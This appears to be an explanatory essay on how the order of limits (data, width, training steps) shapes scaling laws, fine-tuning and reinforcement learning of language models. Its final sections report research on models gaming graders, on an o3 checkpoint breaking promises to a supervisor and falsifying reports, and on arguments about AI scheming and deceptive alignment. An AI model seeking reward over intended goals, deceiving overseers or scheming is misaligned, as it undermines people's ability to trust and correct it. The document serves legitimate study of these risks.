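### Why developers train past the compute-optimal ratio

A ratio of 680 tokens per parameter is more than 30 times the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. Developers accept this inefficiency because they pay for training once, but a larger model costs more to run every time someone uses it. The numbers below use the re-fitted scaling law to show this trade-off for K2-Horizon 32B. They are only illustrative, because the law describes models trained on different text. Excess loss is the predicted loss minus E, the entropy of text.

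| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 0.135 |
| Compute-optimal model with the same budget | 200 billion | 3.5 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 0.110 |
| Compute-optimal model with the same loss | 110 billion | 2.0 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.135 |

A developer could have reached this loss by training a model with 110 billion parameters, using about a third of the compute. But generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the smaller model saves about 1.6 × 10^11 operations per token. These savings offset its extra training compute after it generates just under 20 trillion tokens. The smaller model also fits on cheaper hardware.

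The K2 Team chose its model sizes with such uses in mind. The 0.9B model, which has the highest ratio of tokens to total parameters in the table, is for phones, and the 32B model is for organizations that run their own assistants. The compute needed to serve a model also affects its shape. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025), Moonshot gave Kimi K2 half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3. Doubling them would have lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2% but raised the compute needed to run the model on long texts by 83%.

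When a model will be used heavily, developers therefore have reason to train it on more data than is compute-optimal for its capacity, which moves training toward the data-first limit.

### Which parameters count in a mixture of experts?

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 670 tokens per active parameter, or 21 per total parameter. The first figure is far above the compute-optimal ratio for dense models, while the second is almost equal to it. Moonshot trained *Kimi K2* (2025) on about 480 tokens per active parameter, or 16 per total parameter.

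Active parameters determine the compute per token, but total parameters may matter more for the loss. The K2 Team trained its dense 32B model and its 36B-A4B mixture on the same data for the same number of steps. The mixture has one seventh as many active parameters, but its loss stayed close to the dense model's throughout, though slightly higher. It scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower on four benchmarks. In this comparison, the mixture behaved more like a model with 32 billion parameters than one with five billion. Its attention layers also differed from the dense model's, so the experts may not be the only reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 activate an even smaller share of their parameters, so the total count could be more misleading for them.

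Width is ambiguous too. In K2-Horizon 375B-A23B, each expert has an inner width of 1,792. Nine experts process each token, with a combined width of 16,128, and all 193 experts in a layer have a combined width of about 346,000. T/n is 251, 28 or 1.3, depending on which of these widths is used as n.

Adding experts also differs from widening a layer, because every neuron in a dense layer processes every token. The 375B model's router sends each token to eight of 192 experts, and a ninth, shared expert processes every token. If the load is balanced, each of the 192 processes only about 630 billion of the 15.1 trillion tokens. If the number of experts went to infinity with the data fixed, the average expert's share of the tokens would shrink to zero. The existing width limits don't cover this case.

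### The scaling rules developers use

For the depth and width of its dense models from 3.7B to 32B, the K2 Team copied the shapes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It chose learning rates by experiment. In a series of small dense models, the best learning rate fell approximately as

learning rate ∝ 1/√N

where N is the number of active parameters. The K2 Team notes that this fits the behaviour of the standard parameterization. For hidden layers, the rule is also close to μP. Since N is roughly n²L, the learning rate falls as about 1/n at a fixed depth, and μP also divides the hidden layers' learning rate by n under Adam. The K2 Team's rule applies the same rate to the other layers as well.

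When the K2 Team raised the number of experts from 4 to 128 in small models of width 256, the best learning rate showed no consistent trend, though the results were noisy. In the final runs, the 36B-A4B mixture-of-experts model used the same learning rate as the 3.7B dense model, which has the same width and about a tenth of the total parameters.

DeepSeek trains most of its weights with Muon, an optimizer that makes each update to a weight matrix act about equally strongly in every direction. It then rescales the update so that a typical entry is 0.18 times the learning rate. For a square matrix of width n and inputs of typical size 1, one step therefore changes each output by about

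0.18 × learning rate × √n

To keep the percentage change per step constant as the network's width n grows, the learning rate has to fall as 1/√n. DeepSeek's peak learning rates fit that rule. They were 0.00027 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 0.0002 for the wider DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gives a change of about 0.3% per step in both. Two models aren't enough to show that DeepSeek chose the rates for this reason.

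Developers also scale other settings along with the model. For the four K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens, the K2 Team kept AdamW's memory, as a fraction of the run, approximately proportional to 1/√(tokens per active parameter). The models' normalized loss curves were nearly identical, even though they ranged from 680 to about 5,800 tokens per active parameter. Bergsma and colleagues had found that such curves coincide when tokens per parameter and the memory fraction are both constant across models. The K2-Horizon result suggests that the curves can also coincide when both change together, although this result covers only the loss.

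Batch sizes depend more on precedent. The K2 Team started from DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens and halved its target for the 375B model after small experiments favoured smaller batches. Schaipp's formula, extrapolated far beyond the runs behind it, gives about 24 million tokens for a 22-trillion-token run, close to the 20 million the K2 Team used. It gives 36 million for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a third of the actual figure, but Schaipp fitted it to runs with AdamW, not Muon. Li and colleagues found that developers of most recent open models change the batch size during training, usually in stages chosen by rule of thumb. Real runs therefore follow a joint path in training steps and batch size, but theory does not prescribe that path.

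### Are large language models near the kernel regime?

A study from July 2025 raises the possibility that they are. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, looked for the width at which networks start to behave like kernel methods. They trained fully connected networks with three or four layers on only 100 images, taken from one of three standard datasets. Each network had a standard initialization and saw all 100 images at every step. They then calculated the empirical NTK on 128 test images and measured two of its properties:

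- **Change in the trace.** The trace is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues, which measures its overall size. They recorded how much it changed by the point of lowest test loss, relative to its initial value. In the kernel regime, this change is zero.
- **Effective rank.** This is roughly the number of independent patterns that the kernel can learn at a comparable speed. In the kernel regime, it stops depending on width.

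Beyond a certain width n, the relative change in the trace fell as about n^(−0.7) to n^(−0.8). The effective rank rose with width, then levelled off, in most cases at about that same width, which was about 500 for the two simpler datasets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Nikolaou and colleagues interpret it as the largest width that supports feature learning, and note that the feed-forward layers of language models are more than ten times as wide. In Mistral-7B, for example, the width is 14,336.

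The experiment shows that kernel-like behaviour can begin at modest widths, but it is weak evidence about language models, mainly because they train on far more data relative to their width. At the transition, the networks' width was five to ten times the number of training images, whereas K2-Horizon 32B has billions of tokens per unit of width. Nikolaou and colleagues didn't measure how the transition width changes with the amount of data. If it grew only as the square root of the amount of data, a transition at 500 for 100 images would correspond to a width of about 230 million for 22 trillion tokens.

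The kernel still changes in networks wider than the transition, but the change shrinks as width grows. With an exponent of −0.75, a network ten times as wide would still have 18% of the change. The trace measures only the kernel's size, so it can stay constant while the kernel's similarities between inputs change. The learning rate may also matter. Nikolaou and colleagues made it small enough for training to take 400 to 1,000 passes, whereas Haas and colleagues found that standard networks learn features partly because developers use larger learning rates than the kernel limit allows. Nikolaou and colleagues also say that the widths don't directly generalize to transformers, and that a large dataset could shift the transition to larger models.

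The published settings of real runs point the other way, because they imply that the weights move far from their initial values. K2-Horizon 32B kept a constant learning rate after its warm-up, so over 1.1 million steps weight decay shrank the direct contribution of the initial weights to about

e^(−0.00015 × 0.06 × 1,100,000) ≈ 0.00005

or 0.005% of its starting size. Almost everything in the final weights comes from training updates. Similarly, if each step changes the outputs of DeepSeek-V4's layers by 0.3%, a few hundred steps in a consistent direction are enough to change them by their own size, and the run has at least 350,000 steps. A linear model around the initial weights can't describe either run. The kernel could still change little over a short stretch late in training, which these calculations don't rule out.

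### Is text running short?

A shortage of text could push developers toward the opposite ordering, in which capacity grows faster than data. Under the re-fitted scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute requires about three times as much text. If developers can't find that much, they have to use the compute for more parameters, more passes over the same text or model-generated text.

So far, the data have kept up in the best-documented series of models. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. The table shows what changed between them:

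| Quantity | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 33 trillion | 2.2 times |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 49 billion | 1.3 times |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.4 times |
| Approximate training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.0 times |

Data grew faster than active parameters and almost as fast as total parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much smaller model, was then trained on even more data, 45 trillion tokens.

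Moonshot has increased both data and capacity across its Kimi models. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, which roughly doubled its data at a fixed capacity. Kimi K3 then increased the capacity. arxiviq's *Kimi K3* reports that active parameters rose from 32.6 billion in K2 to 104.2 billion, and total parameters from 1.04 trillion to 2.78 trillion. K3 would need about 50 trillion tokens to match K2's original ratio of tokens to active parameters.

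Token counts also overstate the amount of independent text. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens behind the K2-Horizon models are synthetic, which the K2 Team presents as evidence that generated text can make up a major part of pretraining data. DeepSeek was more cautious with V4.1-Flash, removing model-generated text that added little information because it considers such text a hidden form of repetition that may do harm in long runs. It also sets the number of passes over its training samples, so D can exceed the amount of distinct text.

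How much this matters depends on how far a model is from overfitting. Even without counting synthetic tokens, K2-Horizon 32B had about 370 tokens per parameter. Kim and colleagues found that, with ordinary weight decay, increasing model size began to hurt performance somewhere between 0.33 and 0.14 distinct tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 21 tokens per total parameter. If the supply of text stopped growing, its successors would need about 60 times as many parameters to reach a ratio of 0.33. At the growth rate from V3 to V4-Pro, that would take about five more generations. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from small dense models.

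## Which ordering do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning resemble?

After pretraining, developers train a model further, either on a fixed set of example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or on tasks that a program can score (reinforcement learning). Fine-tuning on a small dataset often resembles the width-first limit, except that the fixed features come from pretraining instead of random weights. Reinforcement learning is closer to a limit in which capacity stays fixed while the number of attempts grows. But real runs end long before the model has produced every output it could, so the result also depends on which outputs were likely at the start.

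### What changes after pretraining

In pretraining, developers choose the parameter count N and the dataset together, and training starts from random weights. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning keep N fixed and start from weights that already contain most of the model's knowledge.

In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own data. *The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the process into tasks, a harness (the tools the model can use), rollouts (recorded attempts), rewards (scores for those attempts) and a trainer that adjusts the weights to raise the scores. The usual trainer in mid-2026 was GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely.

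The amount of data is therefore a product:

total attempts = distinct tasks × attempts per task

A million attempts could be one attempt at each of a million tasks, or a million attempts at a single task. As the total goes to infinity, the result can depend on whether the number of tasks or the number of attempts per task grows.

One experiment took the second option to its extreme by training a model on a single example. According to *What is Reinforcement Learning?*, this raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. A model can't learn the mathematics needed for hundreds of problems from just one, so most of the gain must have come from abilities it already had.

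### Fine-tuning as a linear model

If fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights w₀ by a small amount Δ, the output is approximately

f(x; w₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; w₀) + (gradient of f at w₀) · Δ

This is the linear model of the kernel regime, with the NTK computed at the pretrained weights. The similarities between inputs stay fixed during fine-tuning, but they now reflect what the network learned in pretraining.

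Malladi and colleagues tested this approximation in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023) on 14 language tasks with small training sets. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method. In their theory, this happens because the pretrained model already nearly solves such a task, so the weights don't have to move far. The experiments used a small model by current standards.

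In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), Ren and Sutherland used the same kind of approximation one step at a time. They assumed that the relative similarities between examples stay fairly stable, and used this to explain a side effect of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and one training step with a learning rate of 1 pushes down the third:

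| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 95.6% |
| Second | 9% | 4.3% |
| Third (rejected) | 1% | 0.2% |

The second answer loses half its probability, although nothing in the training step penalized it. The softmax function raises the other outputs in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely answer gains probability at the expense of the rest. Ren and Sutherland found that long training of this kind can make even the preferred answers less likely. So a kernel that barely changes can still produce large changes in behaviour.

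Fine-tuning also has a much lower ratio of data to width than pretraining. K2-Horizon 32B was pretrained on about 4.3 billion tokens per unit of width. Fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use about 2,000 tokens per unit of width. This is much closer to the kernel regime, though fine-tuning on millions of examples with a high learning rate could leave that regime.

### When pretrained features help

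Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, studied networks trained on a source task and then on a target task. Each stage has an adjustable parameter, called richness, that controls how far the features move. The paper defines fine-tuning as the case in which the richness of the second stage goes to zero, so training on the target task no longer changes the features.

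Even this definition requires an order of limits. The random part of the network's output is about 1/√n, where n is the width, and the theory divides the output by the richness. With a width of 10,000 and a richness of 0.001, the random part becomes 0.01/0.001 = 10. If the richness goes to zero at a fixed width, the random part becomes infinite. Lauditi and colleagues therefore send the width to infinity first, which removes the random part.

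They worked out the test loss exactly for linear networks with unlimited source data. Let d be the number of input variables and q the number of target examples divided by d, with q below 1. Rearranged, their formula is

loss = (1 − q) × [1 − a² × (1 − 1/(1 + χq)²)]

Here a is the alignment between the tasks, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for identical ones, and χ measures how strongly pretraining amplified the source task's direction. For q = 0.5, this gives:

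| Alignment a | No feature learning (χ = 0) | Moderate (χ = 1) | Strong (χ = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Pretraining never hurts in this table because the source data are unlimited. With limited source data, the features also contain noise, and fine-tuning can do worse than training from random weights. Very strong feature learning makes this worse. Lauditi and colleagues found the same pattern on image datasets, where letting the features keep changing on the target task often worked better when source data were scarce.

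Language models usually have abundant pretraining data, which is the favourable case. But the theory implies that fine-tuning needs many more examples if the new task has little in common with what the model learned before.

### A convergence theorem for reinforcement learning

The best-known guarantee in reinforcement learning concerns Q-learning, an algorithm for an agent that moves between states by taking actions. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state and action. The entry Q(state, action) estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as possible. After each action, the algorithm updates one entry:

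new Q = old Q + step size × (reward + discount × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In 1992, Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, its rewards are bounded, and its rules don't change.
- The table has a separate entry for every state and action.
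- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. A step size of 1/k at the k-th update satisfies this condition.

In this ordering, the environment is fixed first, then the table is made large enough to represent it exactly, and then the number of attempts goes to infinity. The theorem doesn't cover an environment that grows with the number of attempts.

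A language model can't use such a table, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible replies of ten tokens. A neural network has to share its parameters among all of them, and researchers found in the 1990s that Q-learning can diverge when a function with shared parameters replaces the table. GRPO also differs from Q-learning because it changes the probabilities of replies directly instead of learning a table of values.

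### Why rare actions make the order matter

Suppose a model takes a certain action once in a billion attempts. The expected number of times it does so is

attempts × probability per attempt

If an action has a one-in-a-billion probability on each attempt, the expected number of occurrences in a million attempts is 0.001, so the chance of seeing it at least once is about 0.1%. If the number of attempts goes to infinity while the probability stays fixed, the action occurs infinitely often. If the probability goes to zero first, the action never occurs, however long the run is. If the number of attempts grows as the probability shrinks, so that the expected number of occurrences stays at 1, the action occurs at least once in about 63% of runs.

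Even in an infinite run, the model may try an action only finitely many times, because training changes the probability of choosing it. If that probability falls as 1/t at attempt t, the expected number of tries grows without bound, but if it falls as 1/t², the expected total is only about 1.6. A model that quickly settles on one way of doing a task can therefore violate the theorem's third condition.

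Rare behaviours also spread slowly after they first appear. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models this with an equation from population genetics. If p is the share of attempts that show a behaviour, then

rate of change of log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ 2c × g × p(1 − p)

Here c is a constant for the training recipe, and g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of attempts. A behaviour with a positive g spreads, one with a negative g declines, and one with g near zero stays at its initial frequency. Solving the equation gives the amount of training needed before half of all attempts show the behaviour:

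| Initial share of attempts | Training needed, in units of 1/(2cg) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13 |
| 1% | 108 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 |
| One in a billion | About 1 billion |

A rare behaviour that starts out ten times less frequent needs about ten times as much training to take over, because training can reinforce a behaviour only when it occurs. The limits of infinite training and zero starting frequency don't commute here either. With enough training, any behaviour with a positive advantage and a nonzero starting frequency takes over, but if the starting frequency goes to zero first, it never does.

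This makes the pretrained starting point important. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that behaviours present after supervised fine-tuning helped predict behaviours after reinforcement learning, although their frequencies could change greatly. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a similar rich-get-richer effect.

Both the rare-action calculation and the equation treat each behaviour as separate from the others. In a real network, rewarding one action also changes the probability of similar actions, so a model can become better at something it has never tried. How much this helps depends on which actions the network treats as similar, and this again depends on pretraining.

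Pretraining also seems to make many useful behaviours easy to find. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that networks specialized for diverse tasks are dense around the pretrained weights. Its training method makes random changes to those weights, keeps the networks that perform best, and takes a majority vote among their predictions. This method would be hopeless if it started from random initial weights.

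Reinforcement learning may not need to change the weights in complicated ways either. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept only the dominant rank-one part of each weight matrix's update and recovered more than 99% of the improvement in reasoning. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-one update has about 8,200 free numbers instead of 16.8 million. The rank-one part also changed roughly linearly during training. This doesn't prove a kernel regime, since the network's output can respond nonlinearly even when the weights move in a straight line.

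### Scaling curves with a ceiling

Pretraining loss usually follows a power law, but scores in reinforcement learning level off. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, and fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

score = initial score + (ceiling − initial score) / (1 + (M/C)^b)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and b sets the steepness. Many design choices mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but others, including the numerical precision of the model's last layer, changed the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling than a dense model with eight billion parameters.

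The ceiling is the performance that a model of fixed capacity, trained with a fixed recipe, approaches as the number of attempts goes to infinity. It resembles the loss floor that remains in pretraining when data go to infinity at fixed N. A developer can't remove the ceiling by training for longer, but might raise it by starting from a larger model.

The best recipe can also depend on how long the run is. Suppose two recipes start at a score of 0.2 and have b = 1. One has a ceiling of 0.5 and the other a ceiling of 0.6, but the second learns more slowly:

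| Compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling 0.5, M = 1,000 | Ceiling 0.6, M = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 5,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

These numbers are invented, but the problem occurs in actual research. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) showed that an algorithm's rank with one amount of data doesn't reliably predict its rank in the limit. According to that analysis, a line of earlier research reached incorrect conclusions by assuming that it does.

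A curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from its middle. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, showed accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, rising from about 33% to 66% with roughly 100 times as much reinforcement learning. On a logarithmic compute axis, the points lie close to a straight line, as would points near the middle of an S-curve with almost any ceiling. An estimated ceiling is therefore an extrapolation and applies only to the tasks, model and training recipe in the experiment.

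### Siding with the grader

A score also doesn't show how a model got it. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking, in which it works out what would get a high reward and acts on that. For example, a model might consider rigging a test but solve the problem properly because it expects the grader to notice. This is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and the result looks the same as honest work.

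*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two motives by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then uses its grader's supposed style more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader's preference over the other authority's.

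They applied this test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and six pairs of authorities. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to all documents.

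A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the reverse. An ordinary honesty test might therefore rank the late checkpoint higher. The gap also widened in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

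To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority. The test usually identified that authority, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four evaluations. In a model that had learned to exploit flawed tests, the grader's average influence on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. They also concluded that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning by later checkpoints could adequately explain the trend.

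The evidence for a general effect of longer training is weaker. The four checkpoints come from one run, and the increase was small or uncertain in two of the four main coding evaluations. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The difference could come from the model, the tasks or the amount of training. In o3, more attempts at a fixed capacity made the model side with the grader more often, but four checkpoints are too few to determine where the increase ends.

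### What more varied training favours

Training can also spread a trait that it never rewards directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, another result from evolutionary theory. If each possible action has a fixed trait score, then

change in average trait = covariance between an action's growth factor and its trait score

An action's growth factor is its new probability divided by its old one. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two actions, only one of which shows the trait. If training raises the probability of the action with the trait from 50% to 60%, its growth factor is 1.2 and the other action's is 0.8. The covariance between growth factor and trait is 0.1, so the trait becomes 10 percentage points more common, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. In the paper's simulations, several settings had identical reward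 curves but different trait curves, because the trait accompanied different actions.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) proposes a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training setups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

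A rough calculation with the earlier equation for rare behaviours shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts at 1% of attempts there, while a general strategy starts at one in 100,000 everywhere. Both have the same reward advantage. The trick gains only from attempts in its own environment, but every attempt can contribute to the general strategy. In the units of the earlier table, the total training required before each takes over is approximately:

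| Number of environments | Specialized tricks | General strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |

With a budget of 200,000, the specialized tricks win when there are 10 or 100 environments, and the general strategy wins when there are 10,000. The crossover is at 1,000 environments, which equals the ratio of the two starting frequencies. If the general strategy starts out ten times as rare, the crossover rises to 10,000 environments.

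*Physics of RL* found a similar boundary in an earlier toy model, where reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if there were enough different training environments. The boundary was nearly a straight line on log-log axes. The limits of rarity and number of environments therefore don't commute. Reward-seeking disappears if it becomes infinitely rare while the number of environments stays fixed, but it dominates if the number of environments grows first.

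The same argument applies to any strategy that works everywhere, including doing each task as its designers intended. With the equal reward advantage in my calculation, whether training produced intended behaviour or reward-seeking would then depend on their starting frequencies.

 

Højmark and colleagues add that training in a wider range of environments may not separate a competent reward-seeker from a model with the intended goal, because both can earn the same scores. The added variety would favour intended behaviour only if some of the new environments had graders that scored it higher than guessing what the grader rewards.

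## Which arguments about AI systems' goals depend on an ordering?

Several well-known arguments about the goals of AI systems rely on a limit. Some treat data and computing power as unlimited, some assume that training lasts long enough to find the simplest solution, and some borrow results about infinitely wide networks. Their conclusions can change if a different quantity grows first. Whatever the ordering, these arguments also share the difficulty that a system's goals matter most in situations its training never included, and training loss contains no information about those situations.

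### Treating data and compute as free

*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a way to find the hard parts of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Computing power and data are both growing quickly, so Wentworth treats a problem as easy if more of them would solve it. He compares this to planning a road trip. A driver can choose a route before thinking about petrol, because petrol stations are everywhere, but the driver of an electric car has to plan around charging stations.

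With unlimited data and compute, a machine could make the best possible predictions. One method is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives each one a weight:

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets about 1,000 times the weight. No real computer can carry out this method, because it would have to run infinitely many programs. Wentworth asks what would still go wrong in a system that predicted this well, and treats the remaining failures as the hard ones. The method takes compute to infinity first, with the amount of data fixed, and the data can grow afterwards.

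John Maxwell objected in the comments that some failures might appear only in the limit. One example is the "malign universal prior". Some programs in Solomonoff induction simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants could predict the data correctly for a while in order to manipulate whoever relies on the predictions. Maxwell asked whether scaling any algorithm leads to such a problem, or whether it is a quirk of one infinite algorithm.

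Wentworth agreed that a problem isn't hard just because one algorithm fails with unlimited resources. His method removes the limit on resources, which can't make a problem harder because every solution that works with limited resources remains available. If a designer can avoid malign programs by not using Solomonoff induction, the problem is easy with or without the limit. A problem is a good candidate for being hard only if nobody knows how to solve it even with unlimited resources.

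This answer relies on the monotonicity condition, which the best achievable result meets but a fixed algorithm may not. Wentworth's conclusion therefore still holds when the ordering changes if it is about the best available method, but not if it is about Solomonoff induction in particular.

The inference also works in only one direction. A problem that disappears with unlimited data, such as fitted noise in linear regression, can still be serious in practice. The monotonicity condition also requires that designers can leave surplus resources unused. If competition forces developers to use extra compute, and that compute makes the AI system better at deceiving them, the problem with unlimited compute could be harder than the original.

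In the same discussion, Donald Hobson gave a different reason for studying infinite algorithms. He argued that good finite algorithms tend to approach some tidy infinite one, which is often easier to find. For example, brute-force search is simpler than training by gradient descent. This argument depends more on the ordering, because what grows first can determine whether a finite network approaches a kernel method or a feature-learning network.

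### Counting the systems that fit the training data

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines whether an advanced AI system might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He considers a system with coherent goals, an understanding of its own training and somewhat better than human abilities. If developers trained it with standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks, he put the probability of scheming at about 25%. His main reason for concern has two premises:

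- Performing well in training may be a good strategy for gaining power.
- If it is, a very wide range of goals would lead a system to perform well, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do so.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger illustrates this argument in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with three people who follow the Bible perfectly. One wants exactly what God wants. Another wants to do whatever the Bible requires. The third cares about something else, such as mathematics, and obeys only to avoid hell. All three behave identically, but there are many more ways to be the third kind of person, because that person could care about almost anything else.

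The simplicity version of the argument uses description length instead of a count. Hubinger divides a system into a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. Every capable system needs about the same world model and planning procedure, so only the goal's length differs. Suppose training favours simple systems as Solomonoff induction does, halving a system's weight for each extra bit, and the developers' objective takes 30 more bits to specify than the simplest long-term goal. The system with the simplest goal then gets 2^30, or about a billion, times as much weight.

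A schemer is slower because it has to work out how to look aligned before it can act. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. Any capable system already has to represent concepts such as honesty and human values to understand the world, so a schemer saves only the bits needed to select one of these concepts as its goal, which might be far fewer than 30.

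### What the counting argument sends to infinity

The argument assumes enough capacity to represent all of these systems. It also assumes what Hubinger calls low path dependence, which means that similar training runs end at the same simple solution whatever happened early on. This second assumption is close to a steps-first limit. Hubinger's evidence for it includes grokking, because the network eventually reaches an exact solution. His evidence against it includes language models that were fine-tuned on the same data and finished with equal scores but generalized very differently. He leans slightly towards low path dependence.

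In one experiment with the video game CoinRun, an agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Varying the coin's position during training fixes this. Hubinger assumes that developers keep adding this kind of variation to the training data until performing well requires fully understanding what they want.

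This removes systems with mistaken goals but not schemers, because a schemer gives the right answer to every training input. In Hubinger's account, training lasts until the system first has an opportunity to do something catastrophic that its developers couldn't quickly correct. The inputs that would expose a schemer are therefore outside the training distribution by definition. Since no amount of data from that distribution separates a schemer from an aligned system, the argument depends on how much weight training gives to each, not on whether capacity or data grows first.

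In the version of the argument that assumes highly path-dependent training, a system first picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as going right. As it learns about the world, it comes to understand what the developers want better than its own goals reflect it. Gradient descent could correct those goals little by little, but Hubinger thinks it is easier to turn an existing goal into a long-term one, because the system then has a reason to use everything it knows to perform well.

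Carlsmith doubts parts of this story. Gradient descent makes small changes, each of which has to improve performance, so it may not be able to turn an honest system into a schemer. Until the system understands that it is in training, training also penalizes long-term goals whenever they reduce its reward. And its goals might keep changing even after it starts to scheme, which would remove one of the main reasons for scheming. All of this depends on what a system learns first during a finite run, so taking T to infinity can't settle it.

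### The objection from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. There are 100 million addition problems with two numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. In an earlier experiment, a network trained on 992 of these problems. The number of functions that fit all 992 is

19,999^99,999,008

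If training picked one of these functions at random, the function would correctly answer only about 5,000 of the remaining 100 million problems. In practice, networks learn to add, so Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of functions with some property does not help predict what training produces. They estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming.

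Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fail on new data. These networks fitted their training sets almost perfectly but had less than 53% accuracy on new examples, compared with 50% for guessing. Their weights were often close to those of a normally trained network with 98.5% accuracy.

The parody is a capacity-first argument because the set of available functions becomes enormous while the data stay fixed. Belrose and Pope point out that it wrongly predicts that wider networks generalize worse. Their further claim that wider networks never generalize worse under μP is too strong, since Vyas and colleagues found exceptions when networks reused a small dataset.

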